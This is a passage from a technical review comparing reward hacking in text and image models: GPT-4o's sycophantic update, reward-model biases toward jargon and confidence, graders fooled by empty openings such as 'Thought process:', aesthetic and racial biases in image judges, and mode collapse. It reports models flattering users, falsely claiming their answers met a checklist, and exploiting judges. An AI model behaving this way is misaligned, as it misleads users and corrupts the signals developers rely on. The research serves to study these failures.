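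Two years later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

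Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Still, the live comparison was the kind of independent human check that would have exposed the turtle picture at once, and its results favoured the faulty model.

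*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides better evidence on why such a check can fail. The researchers first compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault in a quarrel. The researchers chose posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. On another set, about harmful or illegal actions, the models endorsed the user's behaviour 47% of the time.

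The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Some read a model's response to an imagined conflict, while others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated those responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Giving the same content in a more neutral tone did not change these effects.

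A majority on Reddit can be wrong about a quarrel, especially when it has heard only one side. The experiments measured what people intended soon after the exchange, not whether they later apologised. The study also did not train any model, so it cannot show that human feedback made the 11 models sycophantic. It does show that people preferred sycophantic answers, so if developers train on ratings from people in this position, the training will tend to favour such answers.

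### How far the resemblance goes

The strongest similarity is that both exploits copy the rewarded content from the input. A generator that writes "six" takes the number from the prompt instead of doing the harder work of drawing six animals, and a sycophantic model that endorses a wrong date takes it from the user instead of finding the right one. Both exploits should therefore follow the wording of the input when everything else stays the same. Sharma and colleagues tested this by keeping the text under review unchanged and altering only what the user said about it, and found that the model's feedback changed too. For pictures, an experimenter could request between two and nine turtles and record the number written and the number drawn separately. If the written number follows the prompt and the drawn number does not, the lettering is earning the reward.

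It is less clear that both exploits give the judge a conclusion it already favours. This describes a person who hopes to hear that the other side of a quarrel is to blame, but not LLaVA in Black and colleagues' experiment, because LLaVA never saw the prompt. The lettering only gave it misleading evidence about what the picture contained, and BERTScore then compared its output with the prompt. A judge that receives a question such as "Are there six turtles?" would be a closer match, because the question contains the desired conclusion. Ban and colleagues' checklists use yes/no questions of this general kind, though their study does not report lettering as an exploit.

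Most image prompts also differ from opinions in that they cannot prompt sycophancy in the strict sense. Sycophancy requires a difference between what the user believes and what is true or wise, as when a model agrees with a user who wrongly claims that a medicine is safe. Someone who requests six turtles is not claiming that six turtles exist, and a picture that shows six has succeeded. In the turtle picture, the mismatch is between the lettering and the animals, both of which the generator produced.

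The most important difference is that the error with the turtle picture is in the model that stands in for people, while with sycophancy it can be in the human judgments that a reward model is built to imitate. Anyone who looks at the turtle picture can see eight animals under a line of nonsense, and LLaVA could be misled by such pictures without any rater preferring them. A reward model that predicted every human choice perfectly would give the turtle picture a low score, but it would still reward flattery whenever people did.

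This affects what kind of data could correct the judge. Azuma and Matsui's defence against typographic attacks is trained on pictures with wrong words pasted onto them, where the correct label is never in doubt. It raised CLIP's accuracy on such pictures from 34.59% to 44.20% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by 0.64 points. That is well short of a full repair, but the examples do train the judge towards the correct answer. By contrast, more thumbs-up ratings from flattered users would only teach the judge their preference more precisely. Correcting it takes information from another source, such as a fact that someone can check or the view of a person with no stake in the quarrel.

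The contrast is only partial, because people can recognise sycophancy when they see enough of it or when it is directed at someone else. Many users disliked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and their complaints were part of the reason OpenAI withdrew it. A friendly remark may win a single comparison but become tiresome or alarming when repeated in every conversation. People find sycophancy much harder to notice in a single answer that tells them they are right.

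Whether agreeing with the user counts as reward hacking depends on the developer's goal. If the developer wanted only satisfied users, a model that pleased them by agreeing would meet that goal, and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking would not apply. Agreement becomes an exploit only when the true goal includes accuracy or good advice. Most people would accept that goal in medicine, but they might disagree about how blunt a model should be about a poem. There is no such disagreement about a picture that shows eight turtles when the user asked for six.

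### Closer relatives in text

The turtle picture more closely resembles exploits of machine graders. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that compare an answer with a reference solution and decide whether it is correct. These graders often marked empty openings such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step" as correct with no solution after them, and sometimes a single colon was enough. The researchers found the problem when a training run collapsed and the model being trained began to produce little except such openings. As with the turtles, the exploit emerged through training, and no person who read the output would have accepted it.

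Even so, "Thought process:" contains no claim about the answer. The grader responds to it as a cue that usually comes before real work. The word "six", by contrast, has a specific meaning that matches the prompt. In that respect, it is most like the failure in *OPD Before RL*, where the model wrote that its answer met the checklist instead of giving the requested derivation, just as the image generator wrote the number as a word instead of drawing the right number of animals. The claim might fool a hurried reader, but not one who looked for the derivation.

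Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, which accepted mere mentions of a topic, is a looser match, because an answer can mention a topic without giving the false impression of having dealt with it. In all these cases, as with the turtles, a more careful reading of the same output would still reveal the fault.

Deletion is a simple way to tell these exploits apart. An experimenter could paint over the lettering in the turtle picture and have LLaVA describe it again. The animals would be the same, so any fall in the score would show how much the lettering had raised it. The same test works for text if the experimenter removes the empty opening or the claim to have met the checklist. It does not work for sycophancy, because the agreement is often the substance of the answer, so the experimenter has to delete the user's opinion from the prompt instead and see whether the model still gives the same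 advice.

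## Do glossy pictures and polished prose come from the same bias towards style?

Style is how an answer or a picture presents its content. In text it includes bullet points, technical words and a confident tone, and in pictures it includes lighting, focus, skin texture and mood. These features often occur together. For example, an answer with bullet points is often longer and better organised, so if it scores highly, we can't tell which feature raised the score.

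### Changing one feature of an answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the features by rewriting answers. A language model rewrote an answer to contain more of one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote that version to remove the jargon. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because any rewrite also changes things like rhythm and word choice.

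They did this for length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, which here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, "exercise supports health" is vague, while "exercise reduces the fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes" is specific.

Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. Three people also chose for 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice was used as the human preference. The study reports how often each judge favoured the version with more of the feature, and how often it disagreed with the human majority. A judge can favour a feature as often as people do and still disagree with them on many pairs. For example, if a judge and people independently pick the flattering version in half of the pairs, they disagree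 on half of the pairs.

Across all five features, the judges disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for lists. The judges favoured them in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked them about as much, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15%. The reward models did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with people on more than half of the pairs.

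The reward models' training data may explain this. All four learned from the same collection of human choices. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.18 between the two answers in the Bradley-Terry formula. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with expertise, so annotators may have chosen those answers for the expertise. A reward model that learned to reward the jargon itself would then misjudge the rewritten pairs, where the extra jargon comes with no extra knowledge.

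The correlations fit this account. Averaged over the five features, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. On average, the reward models favoured what people mildly disliked, so they were doing more than exaggerating human taste. However, the people who judged jargon were general crowdworkers, and a doctor might prefer the technical version of a medical answer.

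### Confidence and familiar phrasing

A confident tone can also raise an answer's score when the confidence isn't deserved. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a standard leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. A sensible judge would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

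All five reward models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained with such a reward model can earn more reward by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answers are right.

In a second test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The correlation between that label and whether the reward model had identified the right answer ranged from almost zero to 0.35. Some reward models therefore tended slightly to favour higher confidence when they had identified the right answer, but one showed almost no such tendency.

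Fein and colleagues also looked for a bias towards the phrasing of particular model families. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To measure how characteristic an answer was of one of the ten, they subtracted the median figure for the other nine from the figure for that model. An answer that is probable under all ten models therefore doesn't count as typical of any of them.

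These measures correlated weakly with all five reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some individual models, so some models' phrasing raises the score and others' lowers it. Squaring these figures gives a rough share of the variation in the rankings, about 1% on average and 4% to 16% at the upper end. Unlike the rewritten pairs, these answers also differed in content, and a model whose typical answers are better would produce a positive correlation even with an unbiased judge.

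### The "AI look"

Many generated pictures also have a recognisable style. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes this "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too many blurred backgrounds. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* (2025) also lists overly smooth textures and generic compositions. Krea, a company that makes image tools, developed the FLUX.1 Krea image generator with Black Forest Labs specifically to avoid this look.

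Krea partly blames the AI look on LAION Aesthetics, a scoring model that developers commonly use to select training pictures. Krea found it highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Selecting pictures this way can therefore produce that look before any reinforcement learning. If a developer keeps only the pictures that score well, the generator learns from a collection with too many soft textures and reproduces them, without exploiting any flaw in the scoring model.

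Krea changed how it selected data for its next generator. According to *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026), the company used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, because a filter may reject motion blur that a photographer intended. It also kept AI-generated pictures out of pretraining, having found that even a small proportion biased the output. Training on such pictures could spread one generator's look to the next.

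Demonstrations of the AI look can partly reflect the prompt. *the rise of opinionated models* had a language model describe a photograph of a man, then gave the description to FLUX.1 Krea and to an OpenAI generator. OpenAI's picture had shiny, smooth skin and a heavily blurred background, which FLUX.1 Krea avoided. But the description specified a shallow depth of field and a soft blur, so OpenAI's generator was partly following instructions when it blurred the background. The skin is better evidence because the description didn't call for it to be shiny.

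Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may escape criticism because they are hard to prove false. A blurred background is similar in that it contains fewer details that could be wrong. But hiding mistakes this way would raise an image's score only if the judge penalised wrong details, and HPS hardly did in the experiments with warped rackets and duplicated limbs. A simpler explanation is that HPS rewards soft backgrounds directly.

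### A compromise between tastes

Krea's other explanation is that the judge is trained on votes pooled from many people. Krea argues that pooling helps with anatomy or lettering, where there is a right answer, but does harm where tastes differ. In one of its examples, one user loves high fashion photography and another prefers minimalist drawings, and a generator tuned on both users' votes would satisfy neither.

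The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the first user scores a fashion photograph at 3, a minimalist drawing at 0 and a compromise between them at 2, while the second user reverses the scores for the photograph and the drawing. The compromise beats the photograph in 27% of the first user's choices and 88% of the second's, or 57% overall, and it does equally well against the drawing. A reward model trained on the pooled votes will therefore give the compromise the highest score, although neither user likes it best, and training will move the generator towards it.

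Collecting more votes would not help, because the problem lies in the votes themselves, as it does with flattery but not with jargon. Krea's account explains generic compositions better than it explains waxy skin, which is hard to see as a midpoint between two tastes. Krea presents the account as a belief, without an experiment that compares pooled and separate votes.

### Asking for an ugly picture

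Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that aesthetic training narrows artistic expression. They tested what ten image generators do when the user explicitly asks for something other than a glossy picture. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had a language model rewrite each one to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, faded colour or a negative emotion. Each generator then drew one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption.

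One altered caption described a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, its faded colours blending into the shadows. Given that caption, HPSv3 scored the matching picture 11.89 and the conventional picture of a bus 14.56. The researchers repeated this test with several scoring models. They used a large vision-language model, whose choices agreed closely with people's, to decide which picture fitted the altered caption better.

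| Judge | Picked the better match |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, did best, so the captions were not too complicated for the kinds of network behind PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1. Preference training probably lowered those three judges' scores. HPSv3 started from a different kind of network, so its result doesn't compare performance before and after preference training. The result does mean that HPSv3 is a poor held-out judge for prompts that request an unconventional style.

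Generators trained on such judges can have the same problem. Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score conventional beauty and measured how far the score fell from an ordinary picture to one meant to be unattractive. A larger fall means that the generator moved further from its default. The score fell by 3.2 points for FLUX.1-dev, but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux, a version trained mainly on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. It fell by 4.4 for FLUX.1 Krea and by 9.4 for Google's Nano Banana. For about 64% of the captions, DanceFlux's picture that was meant to be unattractive showed the requested qualities no better than its ordinary one.

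Other preference training did less harm. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore nearly halved the fall, from 5.2 to 2.8, but did not significantly reduce how often its images had the requested qualities. Playground, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that its developers tuned for beauty, showed a slightly larger fall than the original. Preference training does not always make a generator ignore such requests, and its effect probably depends on the choice of judge.

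In the paper's most striking example, Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical "high-aesthetic" generated pictures score about 10 to 15. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures average 12.1 with a standard deviation of about 3, so the painting is 2.3 standard deviations below their average. A flower study by Renoir scores 8.44. The researchers also tested about 10,000 real artworks, and some judges ranked them below pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

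These scoring models were trained mostly on photographs and generated pictures, so an Expressionist painting is unlike most of their training data. Guo and colleagues reply that the reason for a low score makes no difference to a generator in training, since the score discourages the style either way. That is a fair point about the consequences, but it doesn't show that HPSv3 is bad at predicting which picture voters prefer, because the average voter might well choose a glossy generated picture over *The Scream*.

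### When a higher score changes the person

Preference judges also respond to who is in the picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the generators' starting noise to raise the judge's score, without changing the generators' weights. They began with noise that produced a person of a particular race from a prompt that mentions no race, such as "a photo of a doctor". After the adjustment, they classified the person's race again by comparing the picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

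The table shows how often people first classified as Asian, Black or Latino were later classified as White, averaged with equal weight for each of the three groups.

| Score to be raised | Reclassified as White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 20% |
| Amount of fine detail, with no learned judge | 20% |

The last row serves as a baseline, because adjusting the noise can return a picture to the generator's usual output whatever the judge scores highly, and because the classifier makes mistakes. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are no worse than this baseline, while HPS and ImageReward are far above it. As a further check, the goal can be reversed. Raising the HPS score turned 86% of Black subjects White, but lowering it turned only 24% White.

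The researchers then gave the judges sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest", so a better match with the words cannot explain this ranking. When the descriptions were job titles, the judges' scores tended to follow the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

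Raising a picture's PickScore did little to change the race of the people shown, but it sexualised them. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, with prompts as ordinary as a person holding a phone. These experiments adjusted one picture at a time, so they show the direction in which the scores push pictures, but not how far the same scoring models would change a generator in training.

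### Taste or exploit?

A developer could reasonably object that a default style must please most users, and that most people who ask for a portrait want an attractive one. Guo and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the judges' behaviour is not a technical failure, because it follows from the goal developers chose.

Some developers state that goal openly. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate reward for portraits, whose annotators rate facial attractiveness as well as realistic skin and hair. Prettier faces would therefore be an intended result of training on it. *Mage-Flow* (2026), by contrast, uses a checklist that treats plastic or wax-like skin as a fault, so waxy skin would be a failure by its developer's standard. The checklist also awards the point automatically when no skin is visible, so a generator that learned to cover people up would be exploiting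 the rule, however good the pictures looked.

When the developer hasn't stated a goal, people's choices between versions that differ in one feature are a better guide to whether that feature is a matter of taste or an exploit. On that evidence, a habit of using lists is mostly taste, although it would still be a fault if the user had asked for plain prose. Adding jargon or vagueness is an exploit, because the judge rewards it but people do not prefer it.

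The source of the gloss in pictures is less clear. None of these image studies changed only the skin texture or the background blur and then compared the judges' choices with people's. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* (2025) reports that the generator without the AI look was on par with the company's closed model, FLUX1.1 pro, in human preference tests. If most people strongly wanted gloss, the generator should have won fewer votes without it, unless other improvements made up for it. The announcement gives no figures, and a tie doesn't show that people dislike gloss either.

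The argument from majority taste is weakest when the user has asked for something different. A default is meant to fill in what the prompt leaves open, and the prompt for a dim street with a faded bus left very little open. A model can follow such requests without making its default worse for everyone else, since Nano Banana produced high-scoring ordinary pictures and still departed furthest from them on request. If the true goal includes following the prompt, DanceFlux fits the usual description of reward hacking, because training for a higher score made it worse at producing what the user asked for.

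We can't settle the doctor case by majority taste either, even though the prompt didn't specify race. If most raters had preferred pictures of White doctors, a judge that copied their votes would be accurate. But a user who has a picture of a Black doctor and wants a better version of it has not asked for a different person.

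## Why do outputs become more alike in both?

A tuned generator often gives nearly the same output every time, even though each attempt starts from a different random draw. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most probable outcome of a distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five requests for a joke about coffee that all produce the same pun about coffee getting mugged. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in images. After Stable Diffusion XL was trained on PickScore, its pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, made from six random draws, lost their variety of pose and background.

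*Generative AI mode collapse* treats "ChatGPTese" and "the Midjourney look" as the same side effect of preference training. Some loss of variety would occur in both cases even if the judge were always right.

### A perfect judge still favours one output

The goal of training is the highest average score. Suppose a prompt has only three possible pictures, people's approval of them is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge's scores match these values exactly. A generator that draws each picture a third of the time averages 0.9. One that draws only the first picture averages 1.0, and every mixture averages less.

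The KL penalty softens this effect. In the exact solution, each picture's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. If the reference model draws the three pictures equally often, the tuned model's shares depend on β as follows:

| β | Picture scoring 1.0 | Picture scoring 0.9 | Picture scoring 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
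| 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.04 | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.04, a user who asks for four pictures gets the first picture four times in 71% of cases. Average approval has risen by only 0.09.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the training method DRIFT, gives the general result. As β approaches zero, the best possible generator tends to a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability on the highest-scoring picture. Jena and colleagues prove the same for training with no penalty. They conclude that this collapse comes from maximising expected reward, not from flaws in the judge, and call the collapse itself reward hacking. By this report's definition, the three-picture example is not reward hacking, because the judge was right about every picture and people's average approval went up.

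*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) similarly argues that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, we would not want a language model to write only that text. The usual judge scores outputs one at a time, so it doesn't measure variety, which is a property of a set of outputs.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best solution leaves some probability on everything the reference model could produce. That is correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter to users. In the example, the third picture still has a probability of 0.6% at β = 0.04, so few users would ever see it.

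### When many outputs tie

Liu and colleagues' result assumes that a single picture has the highest score, but often many tie. For example, an object detector can give the top score to any picture with a cup to the left of an umbrella. The exact solution keeps tied pictures in the same proportions as the reference model. However, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice training often settles on a few outcomes even when others would score as high.

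One reason is that the generator learns only from its own outputs. Liu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty corrects only the kinds of picture the generator still produces. Once it stops producing a certain layout, the training samples contain nothing that would bring that layout back.

Another reason is that a real network may be unable to reach the exact solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for language models whose answers are either valid or invalid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network can become either a varied model with 98% valid answers and a KL divergence of 1, or a narrow one with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 5. With a penalty weight β of 0.01, the varied model has the higher objective, 0.97 against 0.94. With β at 0.001, the narrow model has the higher objective, 0.985 against 0.979. When the penalty is small,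 one extra percentage point of validity can outweigh a large loss of variety, even though all valid answers get the same reward.

### What the judge adds

Outputs can become even more alike when the judge favors a narrow range of images. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the judge, passing its gradient back into the generator. As the score rose, their measures of variety fell. Faces became similar, and spots of light kept appearing in the backgrounds. Sorokin and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to overfitting to the judge, while Jena and colleagues attribute it to the objective.

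The two explanations predict different kinds of sameness. With an accurate judge, the outputs for each prompt should collapse to the best picture for that prompt, and there is no reason to expect the best picture of a chef to have the same lighting as the best picture of a beach. When features such as the spots of light recur across prompts, this suggests that the judge rewards them whatever the prompt. It doesn't prove it, because the generator uses the same network for every prompt, so a change learned on one can spread to others. A stronger test would be to train the same generator with several judges and see whether the repeated features change with the judge.

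For text, Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific cause, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like material that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same, the judge's score contains a bonus for conventional wording:

score = true quality + α × log(probability under the pretrained model)

Substituting this into the exact solution raises the pretrained model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Take three equally good jokes that the pretrained model produces 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the shares stay the same. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, γ is 4 and the bias shifts the shares towards the joke that was already the most common, to 87%, 11% and 2%.

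To check that raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and found that people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one pretrained model to measure probability and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

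This is good evidence of a correlation but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. Raters could reasonably reward those qualities, and answers that have them may also use more probable wording. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much variety a training run will lose.

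If the bias is real, a more accurate reward model would not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve the bias, and that such effects persist as preference data grows. Sycophancy is similar in that the fault also lies in the choices the reward model learns from.

### Where language models lose variety

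An early study of this trade-off, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found that language models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, but produced less varied outputs. Later researchers disagreed about which stage of training caused the loss of variety.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity after each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter language model whose developers also released the intermediate versions. For every prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared three training routes. Two used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and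 finally reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third route, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning.

| Version | Change from example answers | Change from preference pairs | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
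| RL-Zero | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | −7% | 93% |

The percentages are shares of the pretrained model's variety. In both of the longer versions, the largest loss came from imitating examples, before any judge had scored the model's own answers. Think's examples came from only two other language models. Those models had already been tuned, so Think may have inherited some of the effects of their judges. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Its training on them started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

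Training on examples does not always narrow a model's outputs either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that whether it narrows or widens them depends on the model and the dataset, and that some models start out more varied than the material they should match.

RL-Zero's 93% does not rule out human preference judges as a cause of lost variety, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relied on rewards that a program can verify. It does show that a real training run can stop far short of putting all probability on one output. Variety rose slightly in Think's reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty. The mathematical optimum describes where unlimited training would lead, so a finite run need not reach it.

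Some of the variety was lost because wrong answers, which tend to be wrong in many different ways, disappeared. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss in Instruct and Think would count as real narrowing rather than the disappearance of wrong answers, if the task's overall figure applied to both. On instructions with checkable formats, the figure was 83%.

Varied wording can also hide the collapse from a developer who counts only repeated phrases. When Think wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

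### Sharpening and unlocking in an image generator

Zhang and Liu, whose results on lettering appear above, studied what else an image generator learns from Flow-GRPO. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained on the reward from GenEval's object detector. Each model made 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts that were not in the training data, starting from the same 32 samples of random noise, called seeds.

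Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k pictures is correct. If a model gets 2 of its 32 pictures right, pass@1 is 2/32, or 6%. The chance that eight pictures picked from the 32 include neither of the correct ones is (24 × 23)/(32 × 31), or 56%, so pass@8 is 44%. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@32 stays about the same.

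| Skill | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after | Tries the untuned model needs to match one tuned picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% | 5 |
| Two objects with different colours | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% | 8 |
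| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% | More than 128 |

Zhang and Liu call the change sharpening when pass@1 rises but pass@32 stays nearly flat, as happened for single objects, two objects, counting and colours. They call the change for spatial relations unlocking. The untuned model failed all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 relation prompts, while the tuned model drew those 31 correctly 93% of the time. When asked for a dog to the right of a tie, the untuned model usually drew a dog wearing the tie. Pairs of objects with different colours showed a mixture of the two changes.

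Selection is another way to tell them apart. Using the same detector to pick the best of eight pictures from the untuned model recovers 90% of the improvement on the other five skills, but only 41% on spatial relations. After training, the success rate on relation prompts was about the same whether the untuned model had never solved the prompt (93%) or had solved it 9 to 16 times (95%). On the other skills, those rates were 31% and 93%.

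Their explanation begins with GRPO's groups of 24 pictures. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 79% of groups contain no success. The detector's reward for a relation is all or nothing, so such a group can teach the generator to draw both objects but not to place them correctly. But all prompts share one network, so if the generator fails on many relation prompts for the same reason, its successes on some of them can correct the fault on the rest.

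To see which change comes first, Zhang and Liu trained their own versions and kept 20 of the 80 object types out of training. After 26,000 training pictures for relation prompts, the generator had hardly improved on the prompts it couldn't solve before, so an early rise in reward can come from sharpening alone. After 78,000, it solved those prompts 45% of the time if it had practised both objects, and 13% of the time if at least one was new.

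There are reasons for caution about the division between skills. Relations made up 41% of the released model's training samples, and the untuned model had already solved nearly all the prompts for the four sharpened skills at least once, which left little to unlock. As with the lettering, the judge used in training also scored the results, with no human ratings. The small training runs used one random seed each. (Claude Code, an AI agent, wrote and ran the experiments under the authors' direction, and the authors report checking the paper against the raw results.)

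### How much variety the image generator lost

Zhang and Liu used a vision network called DINOv2 to measure the average distance between eight pictures generated from the same prompt, for 200 prompts. After tuning, the distance fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. As with Olmo 3, some of this fall might reflect fewer mistakes, so they repeated the measurement with correct pictures only. The fall was almost as large, from 0.34 to 0.24. The tuned model typically placed the two objects of a relation prompt apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition for every seed.

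The single-best-output argument can't explain this fall, because every correct picture earned a reward of exactly 1. The exact solution would have kept the correct pictures as varied as before. The explanations that apply when rewards are tied fit better. Plain layouts may make it easier for the network to succeed reliably, and the KL penalty can't restore layouts that no longer appear.

The penalty still helped. A version trained without it had almost the same overall success rate (92%, compared with 91% with the penalty), but gave every picture the same pale background and nearly the same composition. It also did worse than the untuned model on some prompts, which the overall rate does not show. For "a cow and a horse", the untuned model succeeded on 9 of 32 tries, the version with the penalty on 30, and the version without it on 3.

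### Fixed noise and learned randomness

Language models and flow-based image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 produce randomness differently. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so training can change how random its output is. For example, training can shift a choice between two words from 50/50 to 99/1, or spread the probability over ten words if trying more of them earns a higher reward.

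In Flow-GRPO, the network controls only the centre of the bell curve at each denoising step. The curve's width is a fixed setting, and the starting noise always comes from the same distribution. If every picture for a prompt fails, the generator cannot learn to search more widely by adding noise, and can only change which picture each seed leads to.

An image generator might turn eight seeds into eight different layouts, only one of them correct. Training makes the correct picture more likely, and because the network responds smoothly to noise, nearby seeds start to produce it too. In the limit, all eight seeds produce it, even though the noise is as random as before. On this account, sharpening and the loss of variety are the same event, because pass@1 rises from 1/8 to 1 as the correct picture replaces the other seven layouts.

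Zhang and Liu tested this account's predictions but did not observe the mechanism directly, and they trained no language model for comparison. Results from Olmo 3 hint that language models can use their extra freedom, since the same kind of reinforcement learning increased variety in the Think version and reduced it in the Instruct version. But the increase was small, and other differences between the versions could explain it.

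An image generator that produces a picture token by token calculates probabilities as a language model does and could learn to be more or less random in the same way, so the contrast is not strictly between text and pictures.

### When users want less variety

Losing much of this variety doesn't harm the user. Someone who asks for a cup to the left of an umbrella wants it there every time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained Olmo 3 was right on 56% of single attempts and Olmo 3 Think on 93%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful responses.

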